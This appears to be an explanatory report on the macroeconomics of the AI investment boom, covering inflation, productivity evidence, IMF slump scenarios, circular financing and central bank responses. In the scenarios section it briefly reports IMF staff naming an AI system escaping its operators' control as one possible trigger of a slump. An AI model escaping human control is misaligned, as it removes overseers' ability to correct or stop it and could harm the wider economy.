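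How much inflation the extra consumption causes depends on how close the economy is to full capacity. A plausible but very uncertain estimate is that each 1% of GDP in spending beyond what the economy can supply adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation. The extra consumption would then add 0.1 to 0.2 points. Adding the estimates for computer equipment would put AI's total effect on US core inflation at 0.5 to 1 point. The effect would be smaller in most other countries, and November's share price falls will have weakened the part that comes from consumption.

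### How AI could lower prices

If a call centre worker earns $30 an hour and handles ten calls an hour, each call costs $3 in labour. If AI tools allow the worker to handle 12 calls an hour, the cost falls to $2.50. The firm can then charge less or pay its staff more without losing money. Across an economy, if hourly pay grows by 4% a year and productivity (output per hour worked) grows by 1.5%, labour costs per unit of output rise by about 2.5%. If productivity grows by 2% instead, they rise by about 2%.

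Whether lower costs lead to lower prices depends partly on competition. If every call centre buys the same tools, competition should force them to pass on the saving, but a firm with few rivals can keep it as profit. The BLS reported that US workers received 52.7% of business output as pay in the third quarter, the lowest share since the figures began in 1947. Firms may therefore have kept a good part of the recent productivity gains, whether or not AI caused them.

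In her October article, Georgieva wrote that the real promise of the AI boom was a favourable future supply shock that could raise global growth by around half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would make the world economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. A year earlier, she had put the boost to annual productivity growth at 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points (Hashmi, 2025, *IMF Expects AI To Be One Of Potential Accelerators Of Global Productivity*). Most central banks would not notice the low end of that range, which would add about 1% over a decade.

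The IMF's forecasters were more cautious about the next few years. The July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) included no separate boost to productivity in its main forecast. In the October survey's optimistic scenario, companies build more AI infrastructure than expected and productivity rises further and sooner. World GDP in 2029 is then only 0.6% above the main forecast, the China Securities Journal reported. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year from 2027 would raise it by about 1.5% by 2029. The comparison isn't exact, because the main forecast may already contain some gains from AI, but it suggests that most of Georgieva's half a point would come after 2029.

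### Are the gains already arriving?

Studies of particular tasks often find that AI saves workers between 20% and 50% of their time, according to the BIS. Estimates of its effect on productivity growth across whole economies are lower, at less than 1% over a long horizon. These figures can both be right because the time savings apply only to some tasks at some firms. If AI saves 30% of the time spent on tasks that fill a tenth of working hours, and a third of firms use it well, the economy saves 1% of its working time. Spread over several years, a saving of that size is hard to see in national statistics.

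There is also some evidence at the industry level. The BIS found that US industries more exposed to AI had seen larger productivity gains, though partly because their employment had grown more slowly. Horwich mentions European research that found lower inflation in industries where more firms had adopted AI. Both findings are correlations, and the industries most exposed to AI, such as software and finance, already relied heavily on computers and may have been improving faster for other reasons.

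The case that AI's productivity gains have begun rests mainly on US national figures. Productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, as output grew 4.9% and hours worked did not change. The first estimate was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

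However, that cycle included the financial crisis and the slow recovery that followed. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent pace is more a return to normal than a break with the past, and some of the improvement came before ChatGPT. Quarterly productivity figures are also volatile. When orders surge, firms often meet them with existing staff and machines, which temporarily raises output per hour even if nobody has found a better way of working. Manufacturing became slightly less productive over the year to the third quarter.

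Horwich examined measures that run to early 2026 and found no productivity boom in any of them. A San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment had been trending down since 2024. Productivity in information services, where an early effect would be most likely, was rising but still within its normal range. Software prices had not fallen either, even though programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. However, those prices are limited evidence because the software indices also reflected expensive hardware.

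The sceptics' data stop before the strong third quarter, so they don't show whether something changed over the summer. A few more quarters of growth above 2.5%, with hours worked also rising, would greatly strengthen the optimists' case. For now, there is good evidence that US productivity growth has improved since the 2010s, but little that AI is the reason.

### Demand first, supply later

Companies have to build data centres before they can use them. They then have to retrain staff, replace old systems and redesign their work around the new tools, which can lower measured productivity at first. McKay pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to change how firms produced things. But investors can bid up shares today because of profits they hope for in 2035, and shareholders can spend some of the proceeds next week. A single country can import the extra goods its people want,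 but the world as a whole cannot use goods that have not yet been produced.

The table gives invented figures for an economy in which AI raises demand first and productive capacity later. Each figure is the difference from the same economy without AI, as a percentage of GDP.

| Year | Demand added by AI | Capacity added by AI | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
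| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

Capacity grows every year, but AI pushes inflation up for the first four years and starts to pull it down only in the fifth. The pressure on prices is greatest in year 2, when productivity gains are already under way. Evidence that AI is making firms more efficient therefore doesn't prove that it is lowering inflation. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh, who expects AI to reduce inflation over time, and officials who worry about its effect on prices now could both be right.

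In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that the additional investment and consumption were adding to demand and inflation pressures without matching gains in productivity (Carrier Management, 2025). McKay similarly argued in August 2026 that AI had added more to demand than to the economy's capacity.

The fall in year 5 is not guaranteed either. Higher productivity eventually raises incomes, and people spend most of what they earn, so demand could grow as fast as capacity. *From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025) uses a model of the US economy to examine how the effect on inflation depends on what AI does to jobs. If AI makes workers more useful, output grows strongly but so does inflationary pressure. If it mostly replaces them, the same investment is much less inflationary, presumably because wages and household spending are weaker, which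 means some of the relief on prices comes at workers' expense.

### What a slowdown would do to prices

Memory prices would probably respond first, since chipmakers could redirect supply to phones and laptops. Even if computer equipment just stayed at its July 2026 price for a year, the 0.3 points it was adding to US core inflation would disappear. If its price went back to falling by 6.5% a year, core inflation would be more than 0.4 points lower. Some of this could happen without any slowdown, as new memory factories open.

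Electricity prices would take longer to fall. Builders would first finish the projects they had started, existing data centres would keep running, and households would still be paying for grid equipment that utilities had already bought. If utilities had expanded for data centres that never opened, other customers might have to cover part of the cost.

Suppose companies in the table's economy cut AI investment sharply in year 3, so that AI adds 0.6 to demand instead of 1.2, and 0.5 to capacity instead of 0.7. Excess demand is then 0.1 instead of 0.5. If investment stays low, by year 5 AI might be adding 0.5 to demand and only 0.7 to capacity. Excess demand would then be −0.2, compared with −0.4 if the boom had continued. Inflation is therefore lower in the first years after the cutback, but higher later, than it would have been with continued investment.

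The later effect on prices depends on why companies cut back. In April the IMF warned that AI investment could fall even if AI did raise productivity, because stiffer competition might reduce AI companies' expected profits. Other firms could then continue to adopt cheap AI tools that run on existing data centres. If capacity in the example still reached 1.7 in year 5, excess demand would be −1.2, so pressure on prices would ease both early and late.

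A slowdown caused by shortages would be much less helpful. Participants in an IMF workshop identified energy, grid capacity and data centre infrastructure as constraints on economy-wide productivity gains, even if the technology improves rapidly. If companies wanted to build but could not get enough power, they would keep bidding up the price of whatever was available, and the productivity gains would still arrive late.

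A third possibility is that companies stop building because AI turns out to be less useful than they had hoped. In that case, the productivity gains expected to hold down prices would not have come even if building had continued. A central bank that had counted on those gains would have to raise its inflation forecast for later years, even as weaker demand pulled inflation down.

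## How an AI slump would spread, and how large the IMF thinks it would be

If companies stopped building data centres in the United States altogether, the direct loss would be fairly small, at about 0.6% of US output. That figure is based on data-centre spending of about 2.5% of GDP, with three quarters of it going on imports, as Furman assumed. IMF staff still count an AI slump among the main risks to the world economy, because falling share prices, more expensive credit and lost exports would add to the damage.

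### From disappointed investors to cancelled projects

Investors could lose patience with AI even if it eventually delivers what they hoped for. Georgieva said on 16 October that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will earn in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, according to Ifeng's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting from the Bangkok meetings. She thought some turbulence would be hard to avoid, and she worried that investors would pull out if AI did not raise productivity straight away.

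A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can drop long before the profits do. For a company whose payouts grow at a steady rate, a standard formula is:

price = D / (r − g)

D is next year's payout per share, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the growth they expect. With a payout of $5, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 4%, the share is worth $125. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth $100, a fifth less, even though the company is earning as much as before. Shares in fast-growing companies fall further when investors lower their forecasts. With expected growth of 6%, the share is worth $250, and a one-point cut to the forecast lowers its price by a third.

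Profits also depend on how long AI chips stay useful. In a January 2026 blog post, the IMF pointed out that AI companies' earnings could be sensitive to depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. A company that buys $60 billion of processors and expects to use them for six years deducts $10 billion a year from its profits. If better chips make the processors obsolete after three years, the company has to replace them much sooner and the annual deduction doubles to $20 billion, which can make it miss its profit forecast even if it keeps all its customers.

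Lower share prices make it harder to pay for new projects. An AI developer that loses money may rely on selling new shares to pay for computing capacity. If its valuation halves, it must sell roughly twice as large a stake to raise the same amount. A profitable company may not need to sell shares, but its directors have less reason to approve a data centre if they expect lower revenue from it.

Lenders also charge companies more. A company's credit spread is the extra interest it pays compared with a safe government, and it widens when investors think the company has become more likely to default. A wider spread can make a data centre unprofitable even if the central bank doesn't change its policy rate.

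Some of this happened on a small scale during the week of the Bangkok meetings. Ifeng reported that worries about borrowing costs and AI developers' profits pulled down chip shares and the bonds of AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity. Two Australian data centre companies put off selling shares to the public and blamed volatile markets.

In a slump, each cancelled project would also reduce the sales of chipmakers, builders and power equipment firms. Their profits and share prices would fall, and they would cut their own investment. The IMF warned in its January forecast update that an abrupt correction could spread in this way from AI companies to other parts of the market.

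### How much less shareholders would spend

The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. In January the IMF put the value of the US stock market at 226% of GDP. With GDP of about $33 trillion a year, shareholders would lose about $15 trillion if US share prices fell by 20%. If foreigners own a fifth of the shares, Americans would lose $12 trillion. At McKay's 3 cents a year for each dollar of share wealth, they would spend about $360 billion less a year, or 1.1% of GDP.

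That is probably too much. McKay estimated that the 80% rise in share prices added only 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumption, perhaps because he did not count gains that shareholders would have expected in ordinary years. A 20% fall from the peak would reverse 45% of that rise, which on his estimate would reduce spending by 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP. Furman's simulations also imply a modest effect, since in them the whole stock market boom added only about 0.3% to US GDP.

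Output would fall by less than spending at first, because some of the goods Americans stopped buying would be imports. But restaurants and car dealers that lost customers would then cut their staff's hours, and those workers would spend less too. Rich households would bear most of the losses and can usually afford to keep spending, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how nervous this fairly small group becomes.

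A fall in US share prices would cost shareholders more, relative to GDP, than the same percentage fall did after the dot-com boom of 1995–2000, when investors bid up the shares of internet companies. According to the IMF's January article, US shares were worth 132% of GDP in 2001, so a 20% fall then cost shareholders about 26% of a year's GDP. By January 2026 the same fall would have cost them 45%. IMF staff estimated that US shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, partly because companies' earnings were stronger. But the market was 1.7 times as large relative to the economy, so if the overvaluation disappeared, shareholders would lose about 85% as much, relative to GDP, as they would have lost from the dot-com overvaluation.

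### Borrowing and circular deals

For a long time the hyperscalers could pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but they borrowed more as they built faster. In her October article, Georgieva wrote that their share of new investment-grade bonds had risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years and was still growing. Rating agencies consider these bonds unlikely to default, and pension funds and insurers buy many of them.

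The 10% is a share of new borrowing, so AI debt makes up a much smaller part of the bonds that investors already own. But it is a large enough share that a change in investors' mood about these companies would affect the bond market. Investors who had lost money on AI bonds might demand higher interest from other companies too. If the hyperscalers only borrowed less, though, a carmaker or a supermarket chain would face less competition for investors' money and might be able to borrow more cheaply.

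Some investors have also borrowed to buy AI shares. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money loses 40% of their own money if the shares fall 20%, and may face a margin call.

Circular financing could make the losses larger. In a circular deal, a company funds an AI developer that commits to buying that company's chips or computing capacity. The IMF blog article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) described 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments.

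In a single deal with the same proportions, a chipmaker might buy a $3 billion stake in an AI developer, which also borrows $6.5 billion and promises to buy $14 billion of chips over several years. Stock market analysts raise their forecasts of the chipmaker's sales, and its share price goes up. But even if the developer spends nothing on staff or electricity, it has only $9.5 billion for the chips and has to get the other $4.5 billion from customers or new investors.

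If the developer attracts too few customers, it cannot pay for all the chips. The chipmaker then loses expected sales, and its stake in the developer loses value, which hurts shareholders of both companies. The lenders may not get all their money back.

Across the 14 real deals, the gap between the financing and the commitments is about $450 billion. The danger depends on how many years the developers have to pay and how quickly their sales grow. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, and a circular deal can work well if people outside the AI industry eventually pay enough for the product. But the $1.4 trillion is a poor measure of customer demand for AI, because part of it is money that the suppliers and lenders provided themselves.

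Outsiders may also find out about trouble late, because companies that are not listed on a stock exchange usually publish much less about their finances. The IMF noted in January that many of the most important AI companies are unlisted, and warned that their debts could have consequences that investors did not see in the dot-com era.

Some of the lenders are fragile themselves. Direct-lending funds, which lend to companies but aren't banks, have promised some borrowers money on demand. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that borrowers could draw that money just when the funds were short of cash, leaving less credit for the companies that needed it most. Pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers and have put more money into assets that are hard to sell, so many of them could sell the same assets at the same time.

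Banks look safer on the whole, but less so than a year earlier. In the IMF's adverse stress scenario, banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18%. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks short of capital often cut lending, including to customers with no connection to AI.

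### Would the largest companies' cash prevent a slump?

People who think the worry about AI debt is overdone point to the cash that companies such as Google and Microsoft hold. Ifeng reported that Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, said the large hyperscalers had entered this cycle with plenty of cash. A company with large savings and a profitable advertising or software business can survive several bad years in AI.

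By October 2026 some of that cushion was shrinking. The Next Web reported, in an article on Big Tech's $3 trillion of spending commitments, that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. This means their businesses generated less cash than they spent on new buildings and equipment, so they had to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

Alphabet and Meta can each stop most of the drain on their cash by building less, so negative free cash flow doesn't mean that either is close to failing. For example, a company that takes in $170 billion of cash from its business and spends $200 billion on data centres is $30 billion short. If it cuts that spending by a quarter, to $150 billion, it has $20 billion left over.

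But its suppliers have lost $50 billion of orders. The company's cash protects its own shareholders and lenders much more than it protects chip factories in South Korea or electricians in Virginia. So Sheth's argument is a good answer to the fear that the hyperscalers will default, but a weaker one to the fear that AI investment will fall. A rich company can afford to keep building through a slump, but it will only do so if it still expects the data centres to be profitable.

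Long leases would slow any cutback, and abandoning a half-finished building wastes the money already spent on it. Smaller companies have fewer options. CoreWeave has no advertising business to support it, and an AI developer that depends on new funding every year could run out of money even if its largest backers remained financially healthy.

### How the losses would cross borders

Foreigners have been buying more US shares for a decade. In the example of a 20% fall, they would lose about $3 trillion. The IMF expected such losses to reduce consumption outside the United States as well. Georgieva warned that in a severe case, losses from the circular AI deals "could spread around the world" through these holdings.

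Exchange rates could make this worse, because the dollar weakens in the IMF's October slump scenario. If US shares fall by 20% and the dollar loses 5% against the euro, a German pension fund loses 24% on those shares in euros. At the start of the Middle East war, by contrast, investors looking for safety bought dollars and the currency rose somewhat, as the IMF noted in its April survey. IMF staff assumed that investors would be less keen to put money in the United States during an AI slump, perhaps because the slump would start there.

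A weaker dollar would help some countries. Governments and companies that owe dollars would need less of their own currency to repay them, and American exporters would become more competitive. But exporters in Asia would lose orders from their largest customer. South Korea's exports could fall a long way, because in September they were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

The IMF expected even poor countries with few technology companies to suffer, partly through higher interest on foreign loans. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, emerging and developing economies were still paying fairly little extra interest compared with rich ones in October 2026. This helped their budgets, but it also meant investors were charging little for risk and could start charging more. Recent shocks had also used up part of these countries' reserves.

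Government bonds might protect investors less than usual. Investors who sell shares often buy government bonds, as they did on 5 November, and this lowers the bonds' yields (the returns they offer at current prices). But yields had been rising during 2026 because of expensive energy, worries about public debt and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. If those worries continued during an AI slump, yields might not fall much or could even rise.

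When investors can earn more on a safe bond, they also demand a higher return from shares, which lowers share prices. If the required return in the first example rises from 8% to 9%, the share falls from $125 to $100, even though investors still expect growth of 4%. If they also cut their growth forecast to 3%, it falls to about $83, a third below the starting price. Higher yields also reduce the value of existing bonds, which many investors use as security for loans. Lenders may then ask for more security, and the investors may have to sell shares to provide it.

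### The IMF's three scenarios

In its October 2026 survey, the IMF published three scenarios for how AI could affect the world economy. IMF staff compared each with their main forecast, or baseline, which already allows for some slowing in AI demand. The baseline also depends on oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resuming by March 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, AP). If the strait stays closed longer, the world economy will probably be weaker than in the baseline even without an AI slump.

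| Scenario | What happens to AI | Effect on output | Inflation and interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High returns | Companies build more than in the baseline, and productivity rises further and sooner | World GDP 0.6% higher by 2029 | Inflation stays under control |
| Supply bottlenecks | AI works, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with demand | Growth is weaker at first, but the productivity gains still come | Both rise in the short term |
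| Slump | AI or AI companies' profits disappoint, and investors lose confidence | World growth up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028 | Both would normally fall as demand weakens |

The United States and Asia would gain most from high returns. China's GDP would be 0.7% above the baseline by 2029 because of more investment at home and its central place in Asian supply chains, according to the China Securities Journal.

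In the bottleneck scenario, a shortage of chips and other supplies slows AI-driven growth and raises inflation at the same time.

The slump scenario has the opposite effect on demand, as US investment falls, Asian exports suffer and share prices plunge. The last cell of the table follows from the usual effects of a demand shock. The weaker dollar would push US prices up slightly by making imports more expensive, but lost spending and cheaper chips would probably push them down by more.

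Poor profits are only one possible trigger. According to Ifeng, IMF staff also mentioned that an AI system could escape its operators' control, or that someone could use AI in a devastating cyberattack. The danger of such an attack was already growing. Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in more than 70% of cases in 2026 so far, attackers exploited a software flaw before the provider had any real time to fix it, more than double the share in 2021.

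The same part of the October survey includes a separate scenario for trouble in commodity and bond markets. Hou also describes IMF staff's analysis of a broad fall in asset prices that starts because investors become less optimistic, not because of AI or the war. Investors would move money into safe assets, and emerging economies would face weaker currencies and more expensive credit. These events could easily happen together. For example, an oil shock that raises bond yields would also lower AI share prices.

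### How large is the slump?

Press accounts give two estimates of the slump's size. In one, world GDP is 1.1% lower and US GDP 1.8% lower by 2028. In the other, from Ifeng, world growth is up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028. The 1.1% and 1.8% are probably gaps between the level of GDP and the baseline, because the IMF's October survey charts the scenarios' effects on the level of GDP in a box about risks to the forecast. Ifeng's figure is a difference in one year's growth.

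The shortfall in GDP against the baseline can be much larger than the drop in growth in any single year when a slump lasts several years. If growth is 0.5 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, GDP ends up about 1.1% below the baseline. If the slump starts in 2028, the two measures are almost the same.

That does not fully reconcile the reports. A loss of 1.3 points of growth in 2028 would leave GDP about 1.3% below the baseline, unless GDP had been slightly above it in 2027. For the reports to agree, the AI boom would have had to lift world GDP about 0.2% above the baseline before collapsing, which is possible but not obvious from the scenario.

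Another explanation is that the two versions weight countries differently. The IMF usually adjusts for a dollar buying more in India than in America, which gives the United States a weight of roughly 15% in world output. It also publishes figures at market exchange rates, where the US weight is about 26%. Because the slump hits the United States hardest, switching to market exchange rates would raise a 1.1% loss to about 1.2%. The words "up to" may account for the rest, if 1.3 points is the top of a range or the worst case among several groups of countries.

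The difference is small for most purposes, because either way the slump would reduce world output by a little over 1%. If growth in 2028 would otherwise be about 3.4%, as in the forecast for 2027, losing 1.3 points would reduce it to 2.1%. The world economy would keep growing, though some countries would fall into recession.

The first version also implies that the damage spreads widely. If the United States loses 1.8% and has a weight of 15%, the rest of the world has to lose about 1% on average for the total to be 1.1%. The American loss is about three times the 0.6% that the United States would lose directly if all data centre spending stopped, so most of it must come from household spending, credit and investment in other industries.

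The slump is also larger and comes sooner than the gain in the high-returns scenario. It leaves world GDP 1.1% lower by 2028, while high returns raise it 0.6% by 2029. AI may still be worth the risk for the world, because productivity gains could keep growing for decades, while economies usually recover at least part of what they lose in a slump.

### Why the January estimate was smaller

In January 2026 the IMF gave a much milder estimate. It said a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points, from the 3.3% it then expected to about 2.9%. It also said AI could raise global activity by 0.3% in 2026 if the technology began to improve productivity as promised.

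The October slump is about three times as severe, but the two figures describe different scenarios, so the difference doesn't measure a change in how worried the IMF was. The January figure came from a scenario of a moderate correction in the IMF's October 2025 survey. According to the January article, the damage would be worse if technology investment fell more sharply, share prices dropped further or productivity gains were smaller than expected. Workers and equipment would also have to move to other industries, which takes time and costs money. The October 2026 slump includes a drop in investment and a plunge in share prices, so one would expect a larger loss.

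AI investment had also grown between the two estimates, so the same percentage fall in spending would have produced a larger loss of output in October than in January. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the larger loss came from this growth and how much from the harsher assumptions.

### What such models leave out

In the April 2026 survey, IMF staff built their main forecast from separate projections for each country, but used a model of the whole world economy for the downside scenarios. For the scenario of a longer war, they assumed that oil prices would rise 80% and gas prices 160% above their January forecast. They also added half a percentage point to the premium that companies in advanced economies and China pay to borrow, and a full point in other emerging markets. The model then calculated the effects on growth and inflation.

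An AI scenario built in this way starts with assumptions about how far share prices and investment fall. The model can estimate how those falls affect jobs, trade and prices, but it cannot predict how far share prices will fall. If IMF staff had assumed a drop twice as large, they would have estimated a much larger loss of output. The first question in judging the estimate is therefore whether the assumed fall in AI investment and share prices is realistic.

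Models of the whole economy also tend to group companies together. They may include a rise in average borrowing costs, but they rarely track a missed payment from one developer to one chipmaker. So they can fail to capture the point at which a manageable loss turns into a chain of defaults. Averages would hide connections such as the 14 circular deals and the commitments of funds that have promised cash they may not have.

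Other omitted factors could soften the slump. A hyperscaler with strong finances might buy data centres cheaply from a failed competitor and keep them running. Builders and chipmakers could also switch to other customers. A model can include some of these adjustments, but how fast they would happen is largely guesswork because there have been few investment booms of this size to learn from.

According to Ifeng, the IMF stressed that the slump was not a forecast and did not say which of the three scenarios was most likely. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate an expected loss from the scenarios. For a slump that lowers world GDP by 1.1%, the expected loss is about 0.1% of GDP if the chance is one in ten, but nearly 0.4% if it is one in three, more than the 0.3% that Furman credited to the US data centre buildout.

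## How a central bank would factor in an AI slowdown

Central banks have to set interest rates without knowing how likely an AI slump is. Because a change in the policy rate takes one to two years to have most of its effect, they respond mainly to the inflation they expect rather than to last month's figure. News that companies are building fewer data centres therefore matters if it changes the inflation forecast. A drop in construction can change the forecast by affecting output relative to the economy's capacity, the interest rate needed to keep spending steady, and prices themselves.

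### From a slowdown to a forecast

The output gap is the percentage by which actual output is above or below what an economy can sustain without rising inflation. An economy that could sustain output of $1,000 billion but produces $1,005 billion has a gap of +0.5%. Firms in such an economy are short of workers and equipment, so they bid up pay and raise prices. An AI slump lowers actual output. If sustainable output stays the same, the gap shrinks or turns negative, and inflation tends to fall.

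The neutral interest rate (r*) is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. An investment boom tends to raise it. When companies want to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, interest rates have to be higher to keep total spending within the economy's capacity. Households can add to the pressure by saving less if they expect to be richer. In his speech *AI and monetary policy* (2026), Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), used as a benchmark the case in which AI permanently raises productivity and incomes. If people come to doubt that future, they borrow less and save more, and r* falls. A policy rate that was neutral then restrains the economy, even though the central bank has not changed it.

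Nobody can observe r*, and estimates of it change. In June 2025 the ECB estimated the neutral rate at between 1.75% and 2.25%, investingLive (2025) reported. A year later Lane thought it was likely to be as high as 2.5%, according to ABC.AZ's *ECB Chief Economist Signals Shifting Neutral Rate Cap Toward 2.5%* (2026). These figures include inflation, so with inflation at 2% the highest of them corresponds to an r* of about 0.5%. The quarter-point difference between 2.25% and 2.5% is the size of a normal rate change, and Lane argued from the new estimate that one more increase would not cause a severe contraction.

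A slump would also lower some prices directly, most obviously those of memory chips and the computers that contain them.

When weak demand causes the slowdown, the decision is fairly easy. The Federal Reserve has to pursue both stable prices and high employment, while the ECB's main duty is stable prices. ECB board member Isabel Schnabel pointed out in *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* (2026) that this difference often matters little. Weaker demand lowers inflation and raises unemployment, so lower rates serve both mandates.

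### The Taylor rule with numbers

In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula that turns these ingredients into an interest rate:

policy rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Here π is the inflation rate and 2 is the inflation target, both in percent. Adding r* and π gives the neutral rate without adjustment for inflation. The other two terms raise the policy rate when inflation is above target or the economy is overheating, and lower it in the opposite cases. Because π appears twice, an extra percentage point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points, so inflation-adjusted borrowing costs rise by half a point.

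The rule is a guide, and no central bank sets rates by it. Taylor used an r* of 2%, while many economists now use a lower figure. Other versions of the rule give the output gap twice the weight. The basic version uses current inflation, though a central bank can use its forecast instead.

Suppose r* is 1%, inflation is 3.5% and the output gap is +0.5%. The rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3.5 + 0.75 + 0.25, or 5.5%. These numbers are illustrative, though the inflation rate is near US core inflation in mid-2026. Now suppose output falls by 1.8%, as US output does in the IMF's slump scenario. The table shows four possible outcomes.

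| Case | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 5.5% |
| Demand slump | 1.0 | 3.5 | −1.3 | 4.6% |
| Demand slump and a lower neutral rate | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.3 | 4.1% |
| Output and capacity fall equally | 1.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 5.5% |
| Demand slump and more expensive oil | 1.0 | 4.5 | −1.3 | 6.1% |

In the plain demand slump, the gap falls by 1.8 points. The gap has a weight of one half in the rule, so the policy rate drops by 0.9 points. This probably understates the case for lower rates, because the table keeps inflation at 3.5%. If each 1% of lost demand lowers inflation by 0.2 points, a rough figure at best, inflation falls to about 3.1% and the policy rate to about 4.1%. With the lower r* as well, the policy rate would be about 3.6%.

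If the economy's capacity shrinks as much as its output, the rule still gives 5.5%. Capacity might fall short of expectations in this way if AI turned out to be less useful than hoped, or if shortages of power and chips kept firms from using it. People would be poorer than they had expected, but lower interest rates would only encourage them to buy goods that the economy could not produce. The central bank might still have a small reason to lower rates, because fewer projects would be worth borrowing for, which would probably reduce r*. If r* fell by half a point, the rule would give 5%.

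With more expensive oil, the rule gives a higher rate than before the slump, even though output has fallen by 1.8%. The extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the policy rate, while the slump subtracts 0.9. An inflation increase of 0.6 points would cancel the slump's effect on the rate.

Many central bankers would object to that result, since the rule treats oil-driven inflation like any other kind. If they were confident the oil price would soon settle, they could ignore the extra point and go back to 4.6%. In its June report, the BIS called the case for tolerating temporary supply shocks compelling, but within limits. When a shock lasts longer and people base their expectations on recent inflation, tolerating it raises inflation more and does less to protect output.

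Oil prices were at risk of jumping again in late 2026. IMF staff warned in October that inventories were shrinking towards levels that could set off sharp price increases, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The BIS also presented evidence that inflation in rich countries responds more strongly to large energy shocks than to small ones, possibly because firms cannot absorb a large rise in costs, so they pass it on to customers.

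The examples support Georgieva's claim on 6 November that central banks would need to factor in a slowdown. A slump lowers the policy rate in two of the four cases and leaves it unchanged or higher in the other two, but the central bank has to study the slowdown in all four, if only to find out whether capacity has fallen too. The slump affects the rate even in the oil case, because with inflation at 4.5% and no slump the rule would give 7%.

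A lower rate from the rule also doesn't have to mean a rate cut, because the central bank's actual rate may already be below it. If the actual rate is 4%, matching the rule would take an increase of 1.5 points before the slump and 0.6 points after it, so the slump is a reason to raise rates by less. In *Central Banks in a Bind*, an October 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, discussed how the Federal Reserve had fallen behind on inflation. A central bank in that position could respond to an AI slowdown by ending its rate increases early. Georgieva's wording allows for this, since she spoke of the steps central banks would need to take against inflation but did not say which way a slowdown should change them.

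### Telling the cases apart

All four versions of the slump would begin with much the same news of cancelled data centres, falling share prices and weak output. The figures that could show which version is happening arrive late, and statisticians often revise them, as they did with US growth for the third quarter of 2026.

Capacity is harder still to judge, because no agency measures it. Economists estimate it from trends in the workforce, equipment and productivity, and they may revise their estimate for a given year long afterwards. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that Federal Reserve officials in the 1970s thought the economy had much more spare capacity than it did, which made low interest rates look safer than they were.

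Uncertainty about AI makes the same mistake easy to repeat. If a central bank believes AI has raised capacity growth to 2.5% a year when it is really 2%, after three years it will overestimate capacity by about 1.5%, and the policy rate it gets from the Taylor rule will be 0.75 points too low. If it wrongly dismisses a real improvement, its rate will be too high by the same amount. The heads of the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada discussed AI at the start of July at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. None of them could say with confidence whether it would make their job easier or harder, The Next Web (2026) reported.

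Prices and delivery times offer some clues to whether weak demand or shortages are slowing AI. If demand is falling, chips should get cheaper, suppliers should deliver faster, and electricians should find it harder to negotiate large pay rises. If shortages are the cause, chips and power should become more expensive and waiting lists should grow. But builders would keep finishing data centres for months after companies stopped ordering new ones, and an oil shock would raise transport and material costs in either case. A central bank would probably have to make at least one or two rate decisions before the cause was clear.

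On 3 December, at a conference the IMF held with China's central bank, Georgieva listed the data she thought central banks should watch most closely: jobs, pay, productivity, financial conditions and inflation expectations. She also expected central banks to rely less on a single forecast and more on several scenarios, according to Ge (2026) in *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. They would need to explain how they would react to each scenario and be ready to change course.

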